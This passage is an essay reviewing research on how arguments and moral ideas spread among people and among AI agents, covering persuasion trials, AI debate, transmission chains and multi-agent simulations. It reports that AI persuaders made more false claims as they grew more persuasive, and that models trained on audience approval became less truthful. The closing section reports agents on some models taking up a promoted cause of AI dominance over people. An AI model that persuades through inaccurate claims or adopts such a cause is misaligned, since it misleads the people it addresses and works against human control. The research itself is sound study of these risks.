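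Other experiments tested whether arguments lead people to give money. Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey found that a moving story raised donations while a philosophical argument had no detectable effect. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman then held a public contest for an argument that would raise donations. They told participants that they might win $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Participants who read the winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Singer, promised about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 among those who read something unrelated. Lindauer and Singer argued that readers would want to save their own child from blindness and that other people's children matter too. The argument is decent, but its subject is also emotional, and the contest couldn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the subject. The organisers also chose the winner because it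 raised donations, and this selection for persuasiveness would have favoured a bad but moving argument just as much.

If moral arguments reliably changed behaviour, we might expect to see the effect in people who study them for a living. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* summarises a survey in which almost 60% of professors specialising in ethics said it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with under 45% of other philosophers and about 20% of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in what they ate. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust also found ethicists no better than other professors at answering students' emails, returning library books or keeping in touch with their mothers.

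These comparisons are weaker evidence than the classroom trials, because people were not randomly assigned to become ethicists. But they suggest that people can accept an argument against eating meat without changing what they eat. Someone who says that eating meat is wrong but still eats it can pass the belief on, although Henrich's work on costly displays suggests that they will convince fewer people if others see them eating meat.

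### Disgust, danger and moral outrage

Some features help an idea spread whether or not there is a good argument for it. Disgusting urban legends did better in the transmission chains by Eriksson and Coultas, and ideas that seem intuitive can also have an advantage. Claidière and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people remembered and retold stories about bloodletting, the old practice of draining blood to cure an illness. The stories spread best when the healer cut the part of the body that hurt, and other versions tended to become more like this one. Treating the sore place makes intuitive sense, but that isn't a good reason to think bloodletting works.

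Perceived danger also affects how messages spread. Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015), in *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains*, gave people information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and had them pass it along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate. People reshaped them to fit how dangerous they already thought triclosan was, and their alarm or calm passed down the chain better than the facts did. In the researchers' simulations, this made small initial biases more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

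When people rebuilt the argument in the marriage puzzle, they restored its missing steps, but when they rebuilt the information about triclosan, they dropped the facts and kept the attitude. The puzzle has one correct solution, and anyone who finds it can reconstruct the reasoning. The question of how worried to be about a soap ingredient has no such solution, so people rely on what they already felt. Many moral questions probably lie in between. People can work out for themselves that buying bacon pays for more pigs, but not how much a pig's suffering should count.

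Moral language itself may help messages spread. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, William Brady and colleagues (2017) counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "shame", in more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more sharing, so a tweet with four of them would be shared about twice as much as one with none.

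*Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, by Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021), questioned the evidence that moral-emotional words make tweets spread. They built a deliberately absurd model that predicted sharing from how many times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. On data not used to fit either model, the number of moral-emotional words predicted sharing no better than the number of those letters. With hundreds of thousands of tweets, almost any feature will correlate with sharing in some dataset.

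Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a preregistered replication and a pooled analysis of 27 studies, in which each word went with about 13% more sharing. The effect therefore seems real on average but smaller than first estimated, and it may vary a lot between topics. It is still a correlation, because people may use such words when something outrageous has happened, and others may share the tweet because of the event.

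Even if the words do cause the sharing, that doesn't show that they change minds. In Brady's data, the tweets spread mainly among people on the same political side, who presumably agreed already. A sound argument can also contain angry words. An abolitionist who called the slave trade a disgrace described it fairly, and the word may have helped the facts spread. But a defender of the trade could have written with as much outrage about the ruin of honest merchants.

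### From one exchange to many generations

Most of these experiments follow a single exchange, or a few in a row, while a change in a society's morals can take generations. Claidière and colleagues used a model to bridge part of the gap. In every generation, 1,000 new people tackle a puzzle. 10% solve it alone, and each of the others hears *n* arguments from random members of the previous generation. If at least one of these arguments is correct, the listener has a chance *T* of accepting it and being able to repeat it. If *p* is the share of people with the correct argument, its share in the next generation is

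p′ = 0.1 + 0.9T[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

When *T* is 0.5, the share settles at 18% if people hear only one argument and about 49% if they hear three. In the experiment that compared complete arguments with fragments, about a third of the people who had been wrong accepted the complete argument and could repeat it. If *T* is set to that value, the share settles at 14% with one argument and 29% with three. So an argument that does well in a single exchange may still leave most people unconvinced after many generations. How often people hear it matters as much as how good it is.

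The model assumes that a bad argument never dislodges someone who has a good one. This is reasonable for the puzzles, where almost nobody gave up a right answer. It is much less safe for morals, where people often move in both directions. Suppose everyone hears one argument, and *D* is the chance that a bad argument changes the mind of someone who had worked out the better view alone. The equation becomes

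p′ = 0.1[1 − D(1 − p)] + 0.9Tp

If the good argument convinces 90% of listeners and the bad one convinces nobody, the better view settles at 53%. If the bad argument instead convinces half of its listeners, the better view settles at 36%. If both arguments convince 90%, it settles at 10%, the same share of people who would have found it without hearing any arguments, even though people in that society would argue constantly and often change their minds.

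The puzzle experiments measured both chances and found a large gap between them. For moral arguments, we have the students' response to Rachels but no figure for an equally polished bad argument for the opposite view. The students also weren't asked to persuade anyone. If those who gave up burgers could explain why to their roommates, the change of seven percentage points in the canteen may understate the argument's influence. Its influence may have ended with them if they couldn't.

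## Experiments with arguing AI systems: persuasiveness measured against accuracy

AI systems can argue either side of a question thousands of times, with a full transcript of each conversation. Researchers can therefore measure how much each conversation changed the listener's view and check whether its claims were true. This would be impossible for the petitioners of 1792 and laborious even for students' classroom discussions of meat.

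### More facts, and more false ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss a political issue by text with one of 19 large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). The researchers told each model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In the average condition, the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

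The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. This instruction produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which means putting a case in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than just telling the models to be persuasive. That is a little surprising after the marijuana experiment, where people responded best to arguments that matched their own reasons. But these conversations covered 707 issues, many of them practical, such as transport and housing, and the models may have been bad at reframing.

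Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would most persuade the listener, and used it to choose each reply. Among open-source models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

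The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points. They produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. People in the most persuasive conversations therefore received roughly three times as many true claims as average and seven times as many false ones.

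The false claims probably weren't what made the models persuasive. Once the researchers took account of the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasiveness. They also told one model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without clearly changing how persuasive they were. It seems that models become persuasive by making more claims, and that when they make more claims, more of them are wrong.

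### AI systems against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with three groups of skilled human persuaders. The first group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The other groups were professional canvassers and the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their views, compared with a non-political chat.

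| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems at human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but the coaching made no statistically clear difference. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each one, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

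Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. True and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

These political positions would apparently have gained as much support, or nearly as much, if the claims behind them had been false. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody randomly assigned people to hear true or false claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues also note that other researchers have used chatbots both to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs and to talk people into them. In Scott Alexander's terms, that makes a conversation with a chatbot look more like a documentary than a fair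 debate.

The data can't settle why making more claims is more persuasive, and the reason matters. Each claim might add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one consideration that a particular listener cares about, in which case she may respond sensibly to that claim and ignore the other 36. Or she might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, in which case padding would persuade her as well as reasons would.

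These results seem to conflict with the puzzle experiments, in which people nearly always rejected an unsound argument. But the marriage puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, whereas someone who reads a figure about hospital waiting times in a fourteen-minute chat can't check it without looking it up. People may be fairly good at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow but poor at noticing that a premise is false. If so, selection by argument can weed out bad inferences in ordinary conversation, but needs help from fact-checkers with false premises.

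When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI systems had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders was too small to detect. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

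### Training models to win an audience

In those experiments, the researchers mostly chose how the models would argue. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead trained models on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. A simulated audience (another AI model playing 20 characters) picked the one it preferred, and the researchers trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

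This is close to Campbell's scheme of variation and selective retention, with popularity as the only test. The table gives results for the second version. The win rate compares the trained model with the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o, acting as a checker, found misrepresentation in the sales pitches or disinformation in the other messages.

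| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became less truthful in five of the six rows, despite instructions to stick to the truth. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. On the same task, Llama became both more popular and more truthful. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric and more encouragement of harmful behaviour after training. Populist rhetoric in Qwen's election statements, for example, rose from 26.7% to 29.9%.

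The falsehoods can't explain most of the gain in popularity. In Qwen's social media posts, disinformation rose by 3.1 percentage points. If every one of those extra false posts had won a contest it otherwise had an even chance of winning, the win rate would have risen by about 1.6 points, but it rose by 7.5. The audience must mostly have liked something else about the new posts. This fits the earlier finding that false claims were a by-product of persuasiveness and not its source. That isn't very reassuring, because a process that selects for popularity will let false claims through whenever they come with something people like.

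The audience was artificial, which may matter a lot. El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They ran no such test for the election statements or social media posts, where most of the disinformation appeared.

### Pleasing the crowd and winning by the rules

Fact-checking can test an argument's premises but not whether its conclusion follows from them. A model could make many true statements about pig farming that have no bearing on whether we should buy bacon. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the quality of the arguing as well as its appeal. They built a debating platform, PERSUASIO, based on Henry Prakken's 2006 formal theory of persuasion.

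On this platform, every sentence in a debate counts as one of six moves. A debater can *claim* something, ask *why* the opponent made a claim, give reasons for a claim (*since*), ask a neutral *question*, *concede* a point or *retract* one. Each move limits which replies can follow. The platform also keeps a list of each debater's commitments, which grows when they make a claim and shrinks when they withdraw one.

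Suppose Ann opens with the claim that it is wrong to buy meat. Ben claims the opposite and asks her why. She answers that farm animals suffer, which goes onto her list of commitments. Ben asks why that makes buying wrong, given that the animal is already dead. If Ann has no answer and withdraws her opening claim, Ben wins. If she replies that buying meat pays for more animals to be farmed, and Ben accepts her opening claim, Ann wins. If neither concedes before time or turns run out, the debate is a draw.

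The researchers ran 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems, made from three models in three set-ups. Separately, 3,234 people compared short excerpts from pairs of debates and said which speaker argued more persuasively, giving 9,702 judgements. The researchers turned both sets of results into rankings with the same formula, which gives each debater a strength θ and estimates the chance that debater *i* beats debater *j* as

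e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

If one debater's strength is 0.7 higher than another's, for instance, the first should win about two times in three.

The nine AI systems took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking. In the formal ranking, a student came first and five students were in the top ten. The student whom the crowd ranked last came tenth, and the crowd's two favourites came 13th and 14th. Both of these systems looked up examples, drafted several replies and selected the most persuasive.

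Robinson and colleagues conclude that AI systems have rhetorical polish but lack argumentative rigour. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful. The AI systems did better than most of the students under the formal rules, with an average rank of 8 compared with about 14. More importantly, a debater wins on this platform when the opponent concedes, and each AI debater judged for itself whether it had conceded. A model that never concedes can't lose, however bad its arguments are, while one that admits a good point might lose often, even if its own arguments are sound.

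The experiment also covered only one topic, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that readers' impressions of a few turns of debate are a poor guide to who will hold their ground in a full debate. To learn who argued soundly, we would need a question with a known answer.

### AI systems that debate each other

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018 as a way to supervise them. A judge could follow a debate between two systems and learn from the contradictions each exposed in the other. Akbir Khan and colleagues put their encouraging result in the title of a 2024 paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. If that result held everywhere, persuasiveness and truth would go together, and debate would be the asymmetric weapon that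 Alexander hoped for.

Later results were more mixed. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes an experiment by Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna in which one model calmly gave the true answer to a factual question and another gave a false answer with confidence and emotion. The model acting as judge often chose the false answer with high confidence. Other researchers removed the judge and had several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning, answer again and vote.

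Wynn and colleagues tested whether debate makes groups of AI models more accurate. They formed ten different groups of three from a stronger model (GPT-4o-mini), a middling one (a small Llama) and a weaker one (a small Mistral). Each group answered questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, and the researchers compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate made the group less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons. In the worst case, one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge, little better than guessing among four options. In the best case, a group with one of each model rose from 58% to 63%. Many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance.

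When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. This looks like conformity, but bad arguments may have caused some of these changes, since a model that disagreed with both of the others had also just read two arguments against its view. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't significantly help.

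Debate worked much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). Groups of models solved puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either), using what each character said to work out who was who. The models debated one character at a time and could revise their answers after each debate. The groups fully solved 17% of four-character puzzles before debating and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3% to 36%.

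Some of this gain may not come from argument. Working through a puzzle one character at a time gives each model more chances to correct its mistakes, even if the others' arguments don't help. A stronger model also broke ties in the final vote. The tie-breaks can't be the main explanation, though, because the individual models' average accuracy also rose, from 35% to 77% on the four-character puzzles.

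### When debate corrects more errors than it causes

A simple calculation helps to explain how debate can have opposite effects. Let *p* be the share of models that start with the right answer, *c* the chance that a model with a wrong answer corrects it, and *r* the chance that a model with the right answer abandons it. Debate changes the share with the right answer by

c(1 − p) − rp

If 80% of the models start out right, debate helps only if *c* is more than four times *r*, because four times as many models can switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If a quarter start out right, *c* only has to be more than a third of *r*. This is one reason debate had so much more room to help with the knights and knaves puzzles, which most models got wrong at first. In the other study, GPT-4o-mini was already right on 75% to 93% of the questions, and groups made up only of that model barely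 changed.

A low starting score isn't enough to make a group less accurate, however. Groups of three Mistral models answered about a third of the general knowledge questions correctly at first, but only 24% after arguing. For that to happen, a model with the right answer must have been more than twice as likely to give it up as a model with a wrong answer was to correct it. None of the Paris students who solved puzzles gave up a right answer.

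The ability of the models matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues found that when models began a round in a wrong majority, two of the stronger ones corrected themselves 30% and 34% of the time, while a weaker one did so less than 4% of the time. When the majority was right, all of them stayed right at least 97% of the time. So weak models in effect passed on the majority's answer, and the result depended on whether the majority started out right. Adding an able model to the group doesn't necessarily solve this, because the others have to recognise that its argument is better.

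Disagreement at the start also helped. When no answer had a clear majority before the debate, the models correctly identified about 8.5 percentage points more of the characters by the end, other things being equal. Accuracy gained most from the rare corrections in which models overturned a wrong majority. The benefit of initial disagreement resembles the finding that human groups reason better when their members disagree, though here the explanation may simply be that the models conformed less to wrong answers.

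Wu and colleagues also had another model grade the reasons in each debate for soundness. Models that followed highly graded reasons reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, while the rates for models that didn't were mostly below 55%. This is the best sign in these studies that good arguments helped models reach the right answer. But a model that can tell a sound reason from an unsound one can probably also solve more of the puzzle alone, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the arguments.

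The effect of debate may depend as much on the kind of question as on the models. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups but raised it on mathematics in six of the ten. One common-sense question was about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options included "disintegrating", "wearing out" and "falling apart". It is hard to think of an argument that would prove one of these right, so a model that gives the official answer has no decisive argument against two others that choose a near-synonym. In a puzzle about knights and knaves, by contrast, it can point to a contradiction in a wrong answer.

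### From facts to morals

Researchers can count errors only when they know the answer, so nearly all tests of accuracy use facts or logic. Wu and colleagues say that debates on subjective matters may need a different measure of success. Most moral questions seem more like the product question than the puzzle, because people who agree on all the facts can still weigh them differently. If so, we should expect moral debates among AI systems to depend heavily on which view starts with a majority and how fluent each side is.

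The political conversations come closer to moral argument, because a view about immigration or welfare usually rests on values as well as facts. The checkers could assess only the factual claims, and the accuracy of those claims made little difference to how many people changed their minds. Listeners who can't spot a false figure are probably not much better at spotting a false moral premise. They might still be good at noticing when a moral conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but these experiments didn't test that.

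*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) studied debates on subjective questions. It first measured which answers the models favoured, then found that they were more persuasive when arguing for those answers than against them. The paper takes this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This advantage favours accuracy on factual questions if the model's own answer is usually right, but on moral questions it favours whatever view the model acquired in training. A model trained on the writings of eighteenth-century planters would presumably have been more persuasive when defending slavery than when opposing it.

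AI systems would nevertheless make it fairly easy to run the comparison that the classroom trials lacked. A model could write two arguments against eating meat with the same length, tone and number of factual claims. All the claims would be true, and in the first argument they would support the conclusion, but the second would leave out the step from the claims to the conclusion. A third version could keep the first argument's reasoning and replace its facts with plausible false ones. If the second version persuaded many fewer people than the first, we would know that listeners respond to the reasoning in a moral argument. If the third did as well as the first, as the political conversations suggest it might, we would know that they take the facts on trust.

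## Ideas passed along populations of AI agents, in the laboratory and online

When two AI models debate in an experiment, their conclusion usually isn't passed on to other models. AI agents, which act over many steps and can message one another, could pass a conclusion on to other agents, which might pass it on again. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an incident in July 2026.

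### Why soundness might count for less

Agents can exchange arguments much faster than people. The unsound argument that won a majority in 49 rounds because it was slightly more persuasive could do so among agents in under an hour. A sound argument with the same advantage would spread just as quickly, so speed alone favours neither, but it gives people less time to notice when an unsound argument is spreading.

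Shared training is more worrying, because agents that run on the same model may all miss a flaw in an argument for the same reason. Suppose one listener in a hundred would spot the flaw. If a thousand people judge the argument independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. In the extreme case where a thousand agents either all spot the flaw or all miss it, the chance that they all miss it is 99%. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because their instructions and earlier conversations differ and their answers vary at random. Still, it is much weaker evidence for an argument when a thousand copies of a model accept it than when a thousand people accept it after thinking about it separately.

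*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, received 96.64% of all upvotes. If agents mostly read popular posts, an argument has to attract attention before many of them will examine it.

Moral claims face few checks against the world. An agent that writes faulty code often sees an error when it runs the program, but it gets no similar signal when it accepts a bad argument about how much whales matter.

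Others have made a broader case that AI changes which ideas survive. Brinkmann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Culture*, argue that intelligent machines are changing how cultural variants arise, how they pass from one mind to another and which ones win. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human participation, and that this safeguard weakens as AI takes over the work. For moral ideas, that could mean losing a rough check. If a moral code makes its followers ill or miserable, some of them will drop it. Agents don't fall ill, so a code that is bad for people could spread among them without meeting this resistance. (The check was never very reliable, since people can live comfortably by a code that ruins somebody else's life.)

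These reasons are plausible, but each could be wrong. Agents can look up a figure that a person in conversation would accept without checking, and a population that mixes models from several developers should share fewer blind spots.

### Chains of retelling

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied which way texts drift when only models retell them. They gave a model a human-written text and passed its output to a fresh copy of the same model, repeating this fifty times. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured each version's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how likely the text was to count as rude or disrespectful, from 0 to 1).

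To find out whether different texts ended up in the same place, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its first:

final = I + s × initial

If the slope *s* is close to 0, the starting text hardly matters and the attractor is strong. The texts would settle at *I*/(1 − *s*), the one score the line leaves unchanged. For example, if *I* were 0.06 and *s* were 0.2 for toxicity (invented numbers), a very rude text that starts at 0.9 would end at 0.24, a polite one that starts at 0.1 would end at 0.08, and the attractor would be at 0.075.

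Attraction was stronger with looser instructions, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts often looked different after many retellings than after one, so a developer who tests only single replies can miss the drift. Further training could move an attractor or change its strength, so developers have some influence over where texts end up. As in other transmission chains, all the change came from rebuilding the texts and none from selecting among them.

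Nobody measured whether the reasoning in the texts survived, but the result for toxicity suggests a risk. The abolitionists made harsh but true accusations against slave traders. If retelling pulls every text towards the same tone, some of the accusation may disappear along with the anger. However, Perez and colleagues cite earlier work in which models, unlike people, showed a strong bias towards producing factual information, which would help arguments with true premises.

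### Selection with a control group

Selection requires some texts to have more successors than others. In an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), agents played a *donor game*, in which players decide how much to give up to benefit one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived and gave advice to newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those built on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those built on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase in cooperation.

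Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that the design can't rule out another explanation for this apparent selection for or against a moral norm. A model may tend to write more generous strategies than the ones it has heard about, and generosity would then grow even if survival were random.

Their own experiment includes a control for this. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their instructions, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every correct answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) they wrote. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's instructions. The control condition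 had no money, and the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

In the first market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time just to break even. In the second, an agent that wrote 309 tokens, the initial average, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
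|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents didn't know the rules and got no feedback, so none of them could tell why some instructions were better than others. Better instructions still became common in the first market, which makes it a clear case of selection in the strong sense. In the second market, the same process made nearly useless instructions common, such as "You are a silent calculator".

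Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points with selection, but it also rose by 29 points in the control condition, which had no selection, perhaps because the model tends to add advice about careful working when it rewrites instructions. With only ten runs, the rise in the control could be due to chance, and agents were replaced faster there, so we can't just subtract one figure from the other. Still, as much as half of the improvement with selection may have come from rewriting.

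The agents in these markets never exchanged messages, so they could not persuade one another, but the second market is still relevant to persuasion. Selection for brevity made accuracy collapse there because models that write less also calculate worse. When agents argue about morals, ideas gain adherents by being persuasive. Selection for persuasiveness would then raise or lower the soundness of the ideas, depending on how the two traits are correlated in the models.

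Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a setting that tests norms by their results. Agents harvest from a shared stock that grows back, like fish in a lake. They can punish each other at some loss to themselves, and they can see how better-off agents behave. In each round they propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them. The agents are not told how one harvest affects later ones, but a rule that allows too much harvesting eventually exhausts the stock. The models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation. However, the setting tests only whether a norm serves the group, so a norm of stealing from a neighbouring group's stock might also succeed.

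### Influence without reasons

Agents change their stated moral views when other agents argue with them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models from different developers debate moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%.

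They also tried one-sided persuasion with different techniques, which lets us compare information with *elite cues*, a technique close to prestige.

| Model | Views shifted by information | Views shifted by elite cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 42.2% |

If the models had been responding mainly to reasons, we would expect information to have a larger and more consistent lead. But this isn't a test of good arguments against bad ones, because information can be misleading and citing an expert can be sensible.

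*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied networks rather than pairs. It placed 18 to 42 agents in networks with the same connections as real groups of Twitter users, and ran 4,400 simulations on 55 policy statements. When one agent argued for a statement and none was assigned to oppose it, 69% to 83% of the others moved clearly towards it in most networks, but only 22% to 52% did in the most densely connected one. When two agents argued for opposite sides, average opinion ended close to the model's *prior*, the answer it gives without any discussion.

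The agents may have weighed both cases and returned to a view that their training had given them for good reasons. Or the two persuaders may have cancelled each other out, leaving the agents with their original view. In the second case, an open debate among agents about a moral question would mostly reproduce the model's initial view. The simulations can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't vary the quality of the arguments. They do show that reading the debate isn't enough to track the agents' views, since agents rarely said they had changed their minds even when a separate measurement showed that they had.

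*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied influence among agents that gave each other no reasons. In its game, 24 agents met repeatedly in pairs. One agent said a meaningless five-letter label, and the other added it to a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. Eight agents ran on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one, and each group started with memories full of its own label. Over many meetings, the population came to agree on one label. In all seven families of models, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models competed, the stronger one's label won 67% to 83% of the time.

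The researchers describe this with an equation from evolutionary game theory. If x_k is the share of label *k*, and w_k is the strength of the model that brought it into the game, then

dx_k/dτ = x_k(w_k·x_k − Σ w_l·x_l²)

where τ is time and the sum runs over all the labels. With two labels and equally strong models, the right-hand side simplifies to *wx*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1). This is the formula for conformist bias, with *w* in place of *D*. If the strengths differ, the tipping point moves away from 50%. The largest and smallest of Google's Gemma models in the study had estimated strengths of 3.44 and 2.52, which would put it at 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42%. The larger model's label can therefore win from a minority.

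Stronger models seem to win because they stick more closely to the most common label in their own memory, so other agents' labels influence their choices less. Deferring to a stronger model makes sense on a factual question, where it is more likely to be right, but in this game no label was more correct than another. If moral views spread in the same way, a mixed population would tend to adopt its strongest model's view whether or not that view had the better argument.

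### Moral causes as "mind viruses"

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) call an idea a *mind virus* if the AI agents that adopt it behave in ways that spread it to more agents. A mind virus needn't be false or harmful, and the abolition of slavery would count as one among people. The study covered four kinds of cause: the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the world dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over people.

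The researchers used selection to find messages that spread. A language model wrote variations on a message, and those that won over the most agents became the starting points for the next generation. This process favoured good reasons only if they happened to win agents over.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One of them had instructions to promote the cause and could only send messages. At the end, each of the other agents wrote notes on what to remember. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly advocated the cause.

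The two welfare causes generally spread whichever model the agents ran on, although agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 didn't record AI welfare in their notes. The spread of the harmful causes depended more on the model. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 took up AI supremacy, while those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. When the promoter could reach only one teammate, who would have had to persuade the rest, causes of both kinds rarely spread beyond that teammate.

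The models that refused were judging the idea by its conclusion. Developers train models to avoid harmful goals, and a model with this training may reject AI supremacy however clever the argument for it is. This content bias is useful, but it doesn't detect bad arguments, so it gives no protection against a bad argument for a conclusion that sounds kind.

The whale runs show that a kind-sounding cause may need little argument to spread. In one, the first message was a poetic appeal that gave hardly any reason to think whales matter, and the other agents (all Claude Haiku 4.5) replied in the same way. They then wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email.

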